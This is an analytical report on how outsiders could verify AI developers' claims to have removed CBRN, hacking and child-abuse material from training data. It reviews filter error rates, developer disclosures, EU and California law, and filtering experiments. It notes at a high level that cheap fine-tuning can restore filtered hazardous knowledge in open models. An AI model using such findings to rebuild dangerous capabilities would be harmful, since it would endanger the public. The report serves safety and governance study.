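# Independent verification of developers' claims to have removed hazardous content from training data

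## What a removal claim says and what an auditor would have to check

AI developers often claim to have removed dangerous or illegal material from their models' training data. These removal claims mostly concern three kinds of material: knowledge that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, material for offensive hacking, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Independent verification means that someone other than the developer, such as an auditor, a regulator or an outside researcher, establishes whether the claim is true.

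Verifying a removal claim is hard, mainly because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Outsiders can usually query the finished model and can sometimes download it, but they rarely see the training data, and there is far too much of it to read. The word "removed" is also vague enough that a developer can truthfully use it for something much weaker than most people would assume.

### How data reaches a model

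A large language model first learns by predicting text, piece by piece, across an enormous collection called the pretraining corpus. This first and longest round of learning is called pretraining. Before it begins, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers measure a corpus by its number of tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained its two newest models on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens.

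The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes its data along with its models, so outsiders can see how it builds a corpus. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They blocked the addresses of spam and adult sites, removed pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, and kept only English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, cut that to 9.7 billion. One person spending a minute on each, without sleeping, would need about 18,000 years to review them. The team then added academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles to make a pool of about 9 trillion tokens. From this they drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens, leaving some documents out and repeating others. Commercial developers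 may also license or buy data, or have AI systems write it.

Two tools from this process, classifiers and cryptographic hashes, come up often in verification. A classifier is a model that scores each document, and the developer keeps or drops the document depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. *CuraWeb* (2026), another corpus built from Common Crawl, kept documents that a language classifier scored above 0.5 for English, then used a standard hash function, SHA-256, to find and remove exact duplicates, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

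A text's hash changes completely if a single character changes, so comparing hashes finds only exact copies. For Olmo 3, 12.8 billion documents remained after hashing had removed every exact copy, and a looser comparison found that 23 percent of those were near-copies, such as the same article under a different page header. A list of hashes of known hazardous texts would also miss altered copies.

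Developers also add training data after pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and proposes using it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes more specialised data with general data. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, much of it text written by other AI models, including reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a much larger figure of 1.26 trillion midtraining tokens per model, with half the sampling weight on a corpus built for that phase.

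In post-training, developers then teach the model to hold conversations, follow instructions and reason, using example answers, comparisons between answers, and rewards for success. At this stage, DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each of several domains, then trains one final model to imitate them all. The final model can learn something from a specialist even if it was never trained on the document the knowledge came from. Filtering the pretraining corpus therefore covers only one of several sources of data, though it is the largest.

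### Why abuse images, weapons biology and hacking material differ

CSAM is the clearest case in law, but its removal is hard to check because possessing it is a crime in most countries. An auditor therefore cannot simply assemble a collection and test a filter on it. Child-protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints of known images, and a developer can compare its data with those lists. However, the lists don't include new images or old ones that nobody has reported.

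An outsider may learn little from such a scan, as Amazon's case shows. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the company compared its training data with a database of known abuse material and reported the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. In a letter to US senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon put the number for 2025 at 1,098,047 instances of "possible CSAM" and said it had removed them all before training. But a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had set its matching threshold to be over-inclusive, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". (Unlike cryptographic hashes, the looser fingerprints called perceptual hashes have such a threshold.) Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, relays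 the clearinghouse's complaint that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash value. The clearinghouse therefore could not tell from the reports how many of the matches were real.

For weapons-related biology there is no comparable list, and the knowledge is scattered through legitimate science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built an openly documented filter for it. They used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology close to weapons work, then flagged documents containing two or more of the terms. This flagged 8.42 percent of their pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of their midtraining documents. A trained classifier then reviewed the flagged midtraining documents and cleared nearly half of them, so a filter on terms alone removes a good deal of ordinary science.

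Defining hazardous content more carefully only partly helps. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, yet hardly anyone would want a model that knows no high-school chemistry.

Offensive cyber material may be the hardest of the three to mark off. A short program that demonstrates a software flaw helps an attacker break in and helps a defender check that the repair worked. The difference often lies in who runs the program and against what, which the file does not record. Most of the skill involved is also ordinary programming, which developers want their models to have. Code from GitHub makes up about 7 percent of the Olmo 3 mix, or 409 billion tokens, after the team repeated much of it to give it more weight.

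### What error rates leave behind

Four quantities describe how well a filter works. Prevalence is the share of hazardous items in the corpus. Recall is the share of those items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are hazardous. The residue is the hazardous material that remains after filtering.

Take an invented corpus of 10 billion documents, 100,000 of them hazardous, so that the prevalence is 1 in 100,000. Suppose the filter has a recall of 95 percent and wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand. Then:

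- it catches 95,000 hazardous documents and misses 5,000, which are the residue;
- it also throws out about 10 million harmless documents;
- its precision is 95,000 out of roughly 10.1 million, or a little under 1 percent.

The developer can truthfully report 95 percent recall and show that it discarded millions of good documents to be cautious, but it will still train on 5,000 hazardous ones. How much that matters depends on what those documents contain, because five good laboratory protocols matter more than 5,000 news stories about an outbreak.

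Hazardous documents are so rare that the result is also hard to check by reading a sample. An auditor who read 10,000 documents drawn at random from this filtered corpus would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding a hazardous one. In the unfiltered corpus the chance would still be only about 1 in 10, so the auditor should expect a clean sample whether or not the filter ran.

The count of leftover documents may also understate how much hazardous text the model is trained on. The Olmo 3 team repeated its best-scoring web text up to seven times and gave extra weight to science and technology. With a similar recipe, a leftover page of competent technical biology would probably make up a larger share of the training mix than of the pool, so an auditor would want to measure the leftover hazardous text in both.

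### The four parts of a removal claim

A removal claim bundles together four assertions, and any one of them can be false while the others hold:

1. The developer had a usable definition of what was to go.
2. A filter for that content ran over all the data, with known error rates.
3. The residue is small.
4. The developer trained the model on the filtered corpus and on nothing else.

An auditor would have to assess the developer's definition of hazardous content through documents and expert judgement. No technical test can replace this, because a filter may work perfectly on a definition that is too narrow. The auditor would want the written specification and examples from near the border, and could have independent specialists label the same examples to see whether they agree with the developer and with one another. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing public benchmark of multiple-choice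 questions, WMDP-Bio, as their target and openly left the question of where acceptable knowledge ends to others. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a developer making promises to the public has to answer the question.

Evidence about the filter comes from its code and thresholds, from logs of how many documents went in and came out for each data source, and from its results on labelled documents that the developer did not use for tuning. If the developer claims to have filtered all the training data, the auditor has to check every source and training stage. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose developers combined four public datasets of about 450 billion tokens and relied on the dataset makers' quality filtering, adding only three simple filters of their own. That is reasonable for a small project, but if a developer working this way made a removal claim, the auditor would have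 to trace the filtering back to the makers of every dataset. Filters can also differ between training stages. One of the models in *Deep Ignorance* had the strict term filter in pretraining and the more lenient two-step version in midtraining, so a single recall figure would not describe how its data was filtered.

To measure how much hazardous content remains, an auditor has to examine the filtered corpus by searching it for hazardous text, matching it against lists of known material, or inspecting samples. This requires a different detection method from the developer's, preferably a more sensitive one, because the developer's filter has already passed every document that remains.

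An auditor needs something that ties the dataset to the finished model, because inspecting the dataset cannot establish that the developer trained the model on it. This could be training records or a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the dataset that the developer publishes before training begins. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a certificate in which the trainer produces a chain of records that nobody can alter afterwards, and a verifier can use it to check whether a given sample was part of the training. The scheme guards against two kinds of cheating: using data that the trainer did not declare, and falsely claiming to have withheld a sample. If the verifier has the finished model but not the training data, the scheme guards against only the first. An auditor of a removal claim is worried about the second, so access to the data seems unavoidable even with this scheme.

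An open release does not fully settle whether a removal claim is true either. The Olmo 3 team released its training mixes, code and logs, which is about as much as any developer releases, but explains in a footnote that the published mixes are reconstructions of the data sampled during the actual runs. There is no particular reason to distrust the reconstructions, but an auditor would be taking the team's word that they are accurate.

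### Three readings of "removed"

A developer that says it removed hazardous content may mean that it ran a filter, that the content is absent from the data, or that the model lacks the knowledge. People tend to assume it means the third, but often the developer has only run a filter.

Hazardous content can remain in training data after a developer has filtered it. Amazon scanned for known abuse material, so the scan, however well it worked, would have missed any image that was not in the database. David Thiel, former chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, says in The Star's article that there are "always some errors" in sifting such material out of training data.

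The absence of content from the training data also does not guarantee that a model cannot produce it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, from Disney World for example, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Dangerous knowledge could survive in much the same way, with a model piecing together from permitted texts what the excluded texts state directly.

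A model that keeps some hazardous capability after filtering may have learned it from hazardous documents the filter missed, from harmless ones, or from both, and it is difficult to tell which. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a classifier to remove CBRN material from pretraining data and trained new models on the rest. Above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent, which appears to leave about two thirds of it in place. The figure alone does not show how much of the remainder came from each source.

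Filtering can go further than that. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, in which the model cannot compare the possible answers with each other. Yet the same models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, as a search tool might. Such ignorance may also not survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models withstood training on another 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found much less resistance in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins weakened the models on such proteins, but further training on the missing viral families restored the lost performance with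 about US$80 of computing, even in the largest model. Current commercial systems are far larger than the models in either study, so it is not obvious which result is the better guide to them. The words "and on nothing else" matter in either case, because a claim that was true of a model on release can stop being true after somebody trains it further.

The absence of hazardous knowledge in a model's responses also doesn't prove that its training data was filtered, because developers can train a model to withhold such knowledge. Bogen and colleagues stress that information suppressed in this way may still be in the model's parameters.

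Whether a removal claim matters more as a claim about the data or about the model depends on the content. Including CSAM in training data is wrong regardless of what the model can generate, so an auditor has to look for the images in the data. With biology and hacking, the concern is what the model enables someone to do, and the contents of the corpus are only indirect evidence of that. Few people would object to one worrying paper among ten billion documents if the model could do nothing with it.

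## What developers disclose about filtering and what the law requires

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a developer's filtering from a sentence or two in a system card or model card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, abilities and risks. Those sentences usually address only the second of the four parts of a removal claim, that a filter ran, and they leave out the filter's error rates. EU and California law now require developers to publish some information about their training data, but neither requires them to show the public that hazardous content has been removed.

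### Developers' own statements

OpenAI made one of the more specific claims about weapons knowledge in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states in one sentence that the company "filtered out certain harmful data" related to CBRN. This claim is almost impossible to falsify, since removing any amount would count as "certain" data. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than filtering it, because if OpenAI thinned those datasets at random, a hazardous document had about an even chance of staying in.

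OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company used its Moderation API (a tool for flagging harmful content) and safety classifiers to filter out harmful data, including CSAM and CBRN material. Naming these hazards partly defines what was removed, but the card does not explain what counts as CBRN material, how much the filters caught or how much they missed. OpenAI also writes that most of its effective safeguards come after pretraining, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms", so it has little reason to describe its filters at length.

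OpenAI's descriptions have since become vaguer. In the training-data section of its GPT-5 card, OpenAI mentioned sexual content involving a minor but no longer CBRN, and it used similar wording for GPT-5.6. By September 2026, the corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) said only that the data went through a processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information". Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The shorter description doesn't show that OpenAI filters less, but it gives outsiders less to test.

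On CSAM, OpenAI (2025) was more direct, stating in an October 2025 safety document that "we avoid and filter" such material in training. It also names some of its detection tools, including a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, but in connection with content on its services. The document therefore does not establish that OpenAI ran the same tools over its training data.

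Anthropic does not name any hazard when it describes its data filtering in the summaries on its Transparency Hub. For Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) reports "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". That description would be true even if the only classifier sorted pages by language. Anthropic's researchers have published their own experiment on removing CBRN text, but the company does not say in the summaries whether it does this for its commercial models. Nor does it claim that these models lack the knowledge. It treats all three as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it uses automated filters to block requests for such help.

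In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google reports "considerable safety filtering of our pre-training data" for a family of open models, with the stated aim of making harmful output less likely. The same passage lists Google's content policies, including those on child sexual abuse and "dangerous or malicious content", but does not specify which of them the data filter covered.

For Meta, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, the best overview is *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), a survey of how 55 technical reports on language models describe the filtering of harmful content. The survey found no mention of such filtering in the reports on Amazon's Nova, DeepSeek-V3 or xAI's Grok-2. Alibaba's Qwen team described a toxicity classifier, and Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text but kept it, using the labels at a later stage. The reports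 from these five developers date from 2023 or 2024. The survey searched for words such as "toxic", "hate" and "bias", so it could have missed a sentence about weapons or CSAM. A developer may also filter without mentioning it in a technical report. Amazon, for example, scans its training data for CSAM.

The American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model, in November 2026. In the introduction to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company states that it filtered "harmful content" from pretraining data. The detailed section describes removing duplicates, sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material, and personal data. The company plans to add detection "for individual harms" in the future. Reflection AI therefore seems to have had no filter aimed specifically at weapons or hacking, though someone who read only the introduction would think it did.

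Reflection AI worked to keep technical text in its training data. It found that standard web filters would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in its web data on science, code and mathematics, so it built less strict filters for each subject. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, its Beam model scored 61 percent, the highest of 13 open models, although the top five were within a point of each other. A score of 31 percent beats the median expert biologist. All 13 models scored at least 48 percent, including gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI's filtering of "certain" CBRN data did not prevent that model from learning about pathogen work.

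In the passages quoted here, none of these developers claims to have removed offensive cyber material, so there is often no claim of removal to verify in that area.

### How researchers have graded the disclosures

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers to see whether an outsider could validate each one using only the information released with it. On a six-field rubric, only 21 percent of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how developers ran their tests, and lack of access to the material needed to repeat them.

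The audited claims were about performance, safety and reliability in general, and Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, so 21 percent is not an estimate for removal claims. The figure for removal claims is probably lower, because a developer can make a test score checkable just by publishing the questions and settings, which would not be enough to make a removal claim checkable.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers have become less open about filtering. Some earlier teams released their filters and results, and the makers of C4, a well-known corpus, published both filtered and unfiltered versions. More recent reports tend to follow documentation templates in form but give what the researchers call "very generic descriptions". Developers now rarely release scripts and results, with exceptions such as the Allen Institute.

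They also applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted the sentences about named people that each one removed. A list of offensive words removed 2.3 percent of the sentences mentioning Western men and 4.2 percent of those mentioning Western women. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, removed 0.11 and 0.13 percent. The word list removed 20 to 30 times as much, yet a developer could truthfully write "we filtered toxic content" after using either, so such a generic description conveys little. The study concerns toxicity filtering and its side effects on vulnerable groups, but the same problem applies to "harmful CBRN data", where the choice of filter matters at least as much.

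### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to describe training data, one to the public and one to regulators. Under the public duty, anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training data, following a template from the European Commission.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good example of what developers disclose under the template. OpenAI ticked the largest size box for every type of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It also disclosed the name of its web crawler, a collection period from about March 2013 to May 2026, and three earlier GPT models that generated synthetic data for Astra. The only large public dataset it named was Common Crawl.

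The template is much less effective on removal. Its field on illegal content requires only a "general description of measures taken". OpenAI answers that it applies measures "intended to avoid or remove" such content, and that these "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". The answer contains no figures, and the word "may" leaves open whether OpenAI used any particular method. Elsewhere in the summary, OpenAI describes the data as filtered for "quality and safety" without defining safety. Its summary for GPT-5.2 uses nearly the same words about "safety filtering", so the company appears to reuse this text from one model to the next.

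The field also covers only content that is illegal under EU law, such as CSAM. Much of the research that worries biology and security specialists is lawful to publish, so a developer could complete the field conscientiously without mentioning biology or security.

The duty to regulators goes further. Annex XI of the Act requires developers to keep technical documentation of how they obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and how they detected unsuitable sources. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, or to national authorities. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer still writes the description, but a regulator can at least ask follow-up questions about it.

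The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds some detail. Its model documentation form has an entry for methods of detecting unsuitable data sources and explicitly mentions CSAM. The safety chapter, which is for the most capable models, lists filtering training data as one example of a safeguard, so a signatory could choose others instead. Neither the form nor the safety chapter sets a minimum recall for filters.

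Under the timetable in the Act, the Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. The Commission can demand documents and other information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. The provision on evaluations mentions access to the model and its source code but not to the training corpus. The Commission might be able to obtain the data through its general power to request information, though it would presumably have to explain why a written answer was not enough.

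*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably can't investigate misleading disclosures, because they lack the AI expertise. The AI Office, as a specialist body, should be better able to, but it would face the same technical difficulty of checking statements about data against a finished model.

### What California requires

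California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind generative AI systems released since 2022. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, and when the developer collected and first used the data. It must also state whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. A sentence or two is enough to meet that last requirement, and the statute does not require supporting evidence.

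In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston objects that the law is specific about unimportant matters, such as when a dataset was first used, and omits more important ones. Developers do not have to disclose whether the data contains CSAM or information about biological weapons, or what specific steps they took to filter out such content.

AB 2013 also doesn't designate an agency to check the disclosures or give outsiders a right to inspect the data. Anyone can point out gaps or contradictions in a disclosure, as Johnston did, but that cannot establish whether the developer removed anything.

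### How well developers have complied

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any of the public training data summaries the EU requires, seven months after the duty took effect. They suspected that companies were taking advantage of the delay before the Commission could enforce it. Of the five summaries they could find and grade, four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which received top marks, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

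That finding is now partly out of date. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September 2026, a day before the company put the model on the EU market and a month after the enforcement powers began. The timing is consistent with the suspicion that enforcement matters, but one company's behaviour is weak evidence. A passing grade from Blankvoort and colleagues means only that a summary contains enough detail to meet the legal standard, since they did not inspect the underlying data.

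Johnston criticizes the California disclosures more harshly. Anthropic's gave the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. Anthropic also said that its data "may" include aggregate consumer information, to the extent that its sources did. Johnston thinks that the disclosure falls short of the statute and, based partly on a detection tool's result, that an AI system probably wrote it. Yet Johnston also considers it perhaps the best of its kind, and finds those of OpenAI and xAI similarly vague.

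OpenAI disclosed much more under the EU rules than Johnston found in its Californian disclosure, probably in part because the EU template uses tick boxes and narrow questions. If so, a regulator that wanted better information about removal could replace the free-text field with specific questions, such as which hazards the developer filtered for, what share of documents it dropped and what recall it measured. Developers would still be reporting on themselves, but their answers would be specific enough that they could be shown to be false.

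### Why developers say so little

Developers have some good reasons for disclosing little about their training data. A rival could learn a lot from a detailed description of the data, and even Johnston accepts this as a reason to withhold exact sources. Copyright is another reason. Anthropic faces a $1.5 billion settlement over claims about its training data, and litigation exposed its use of pirated book collections, so a company's lawyers would understandably prefer a short list of sources. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

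A full account of a filter could also create a security risk, particularly when the filter covers weapons, by showing readers which topics specialists consider most dangerous and where the filter is weak. That seems to me a strong reason not to publish term lists or examples.

Critics such as Blankvoort and colleagues reply that well-funded companies could publish adequate summaries, since small teams and open-source developers already have. They are right about the effort required, but a nonprofit or public project usually has less to lose from disclosure than a company with competitors and lawsuits.

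The developers' reasons are much better grounds for withholding their data sources than for withholding how well a filter works. A company could publish its filter's recall on a private set of test documents without naming a website it crawled or a term it searched for. It could also report what share of the corpus the filter removed, as O'Brien and colleagues did for theirs. Neither figure would much help a competitor, a copyright lawyer or someone trying to build a weapon.

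In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM), with a model card that includes evaluation details. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) welcomed this as a rare move in a field where platforms have depended on a very small number of opaque classifiers. The card evaluates a detection tool and does not describe what OpenAI removed from its training data. But its publication weakens the argument that a developer cannot safely publish the performance of a sensitive filter.

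## How filters for hazardous content work and what they miss

Commercial developers disclose little about their filters, so outsiders have learned how such filters work mostly from two research experiments, *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's test on CBRN text. Both compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data and found that filtering did little harm to the models' other abilities. Neither reported what share of the hazardous documents in its real corpus the filter caught, which is probably the figure an auditor would most want.

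### A filter step by step

O'Brien and colleagues trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained each version on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The versions compared here differed only in how the team filtered the data.

The team took its examples of hazardous and ordinary text from the makers of WMDP-Bio, a public test of weapons-related biology, who had collected 24,453 papers close to weapons work and another 66,360 on general biology. The filter treated a document as hazardous if it resembled the first collection more than the second. The first collection includes the papers behind the test's own questions, so the filter targeted the kind of text that would help a model pass the test. This is a sensible design for an experiment, but it probably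 makes the results look better than they would for a less clearly defined hazard.

The first stage of the filter checks each document against a list of technical terms. The team extracted terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers and had the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, confirm that each one was relevant to biological risk on its own. The team kept a term only if hazardous papers made up at least 40 percent of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. Searching for them takes so little computation that ordinary processors can do it for hundreds of millions of documents. Any document with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data.

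The second stage is a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge can also appear in a lecture or an exam, so the team used AI to rewrite papers in those forms. The team also had Llama label about 75,000 web pages that the term list had flagged. The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and the filter drops the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

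The team set that threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a very low score was enough to drop a document. At this setting, the two stages together removed 4.96 percent of the midtraining documents. The team also released a version with a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 2.02 percent. The midtraining data contained about 89 million documents, so the higher threshold kept about 2.6 million more of them.

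The team replaced the documents that the two-stage filter removed with extra copies of documents that the term list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. It did this to train every model on the same number of tokens, for a fair comparison, and to preserve the share of scientific text. The extra copies help to protect the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. However, any hazardous document that the classifier missed could then appear in training more than once, so an auditor should ask what the developer added as well as what it removed.

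Building the two-stage filter and running it over all the data took 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model, not counting the search for terms, which takes little computing. About half of that went to generating the rewritten examples, which a developer has to do only once. Running the classifier took about a quarter of one percent as much computing as training. The share would probably be smaller for a larger model, because training it takes more computing per token and filtering does not. The computing required is therefore not a good reason to leave text unfiltered.

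### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Three language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 from their multiple-choice test. In the harder form of the test, called cloze, software separately measures the probability the model assigns to each answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing also scores 25 percent on cloze.

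| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice (%) | Cloze (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Term list only | Term list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Term list only | Two stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Two stages | Two stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above chance, either because they retained some knowledge or because the answer options still contained clues. Their average score on four standard tests of general ability changed by less than two points in either direction, but those tests are broad and would probably not reveal a loss in a narrow field such as vaccine research.

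Anyone who downloads an open model can try to restore hazardous knowledge by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. Safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading alternative that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the relevant passage.

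The protection looks much weaker when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing, and they interpret 10,000 steps as roughly enough to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues agree that extra steps are cheap but expect suitable training text to be the bottleneck, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. I find this more convincing for rare expertise than for published papers, which a filter has to remove precisely because they are on the web.

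### How 2.9 points became 33 percent

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also trained pairs of models with and without filtering, and drew extra documents from a larger pool to keep the datasets the same size. They measured hazardous knowledge with four-option WMDP questions. The unfiltered model answered 33.7 percent correctly and the filtered one 30.8 percent.

To turn this into a 33 percent reduction, they first subtracted the 25 percent that a model would get by guessing:

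- unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance;
- filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance;
- share remaining: 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67, so the reduction is 33 percent.

Subtracting chance is reasonable. A model that knew 11.6 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 33.7 percent on average, and one that knew 7.7 percent would score 30.8. On this simplified account, the unfiltered model knew very few of the answers, so small errors in the scores can greatly change the estimated reduction. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, and at the far ends of those margins the reduction could be as small as 25 percent or as large as 41.

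The same calculation gives *Deep Ignorance* reductions of 42 to 50 percent on multiple choice for the versions in the table, and of 84 percent or more on the cloze form. These results show how much a reported reduction depends on the form of the test, but not that one filter was better, because the two experiments used different models and questions.

Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of classifier and reported their accuracy as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The best, a prompted version of the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used a small fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. An F1 of 0.94 is compatible with a recall anywhere from about 89 to 100 percent, depending on precision, so an auditor can't determine from it how much hazardous text the classifier missed.

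The test documents were also artificial. The team had no labelled data, so it used Claude to write harmful documents by answering WMDP questions and harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions. When the researchers added the top-scoring classifier to their filter as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They also read samples of what the chosen filter had flagged and found the kind of material it was meant to catch, which is evidence of good precision but cannot show what the filter missed.

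### Where filters go wrong

The error rates in *Deep Ignorance* have a similar but less obvious weakness. On test documents from the WMDP collections and their rewritten versions, the term list had a recall of 98.02 percent. Adding web pages to the test raised recall to 98.21 percent. But the term list had already flagged all of those pages, and the rise is exactly what one would get if the list caught every hazardous page among them. The figure is therefore good evidence of recall on scientific papers but almost no evidence of recall on the web. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. Estimating recall on that corpus needs a separate sampling exercise.

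Their filter also removed a lot of harmless text. Examples of what both stages removed include an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, a news story on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. The researchers deliberately erred towards removing too much, and they expect better filters to make fewer such mistakes.

People also disagree about the labels. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 methods for finding pictures of children in image datasets. Annotators disagreed on 63 of 10,000 images in one test set and 15 of 2,000 in another. The researchers left those images out, so the methods' error rates describe only the clearer cases. The effect is small here because fewer than 1 percent of the images were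 in dispute. Borderline cases are probably much more common in biology than in judging whether a picture shows someone under 18, and neither text experiment reports how often specialists disagreed.

The same study shows that a filter's recall can change from one dataset to another. The best detector found 93.9 percent of the images of children in one dataset and 87.3 percent in another. It also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the images without children in the first dataset. The researchers estimate that it left about 519,000 images of children in the second dataset, which had 34 million images.

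Filters can also miss hazardous content in languages they were not trained on. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text, and they suspect that the many translation exercises in the midtraining data confused it. For example, it helped to remove a set of English–French translations that mentioned drought monitoring. Commercial corpora cover many languages, and high recall in English is little evidence of high recall in the others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists filtering across languages, and across media such as text and images, among the field's open problems.

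There is even less evidence on program code and scanned documents. *Deep Ignorance* reports that most of the removed documents its team examined from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site with many programming questions, were probably harmless. Software has to recognise the characters in a scan before a text filter can check them, and recognition errors can make a keyword filter miss a listed term. A model that learns from images may also train on the page image, which the text filter never checked. Neither text experiment reports a test on scans.

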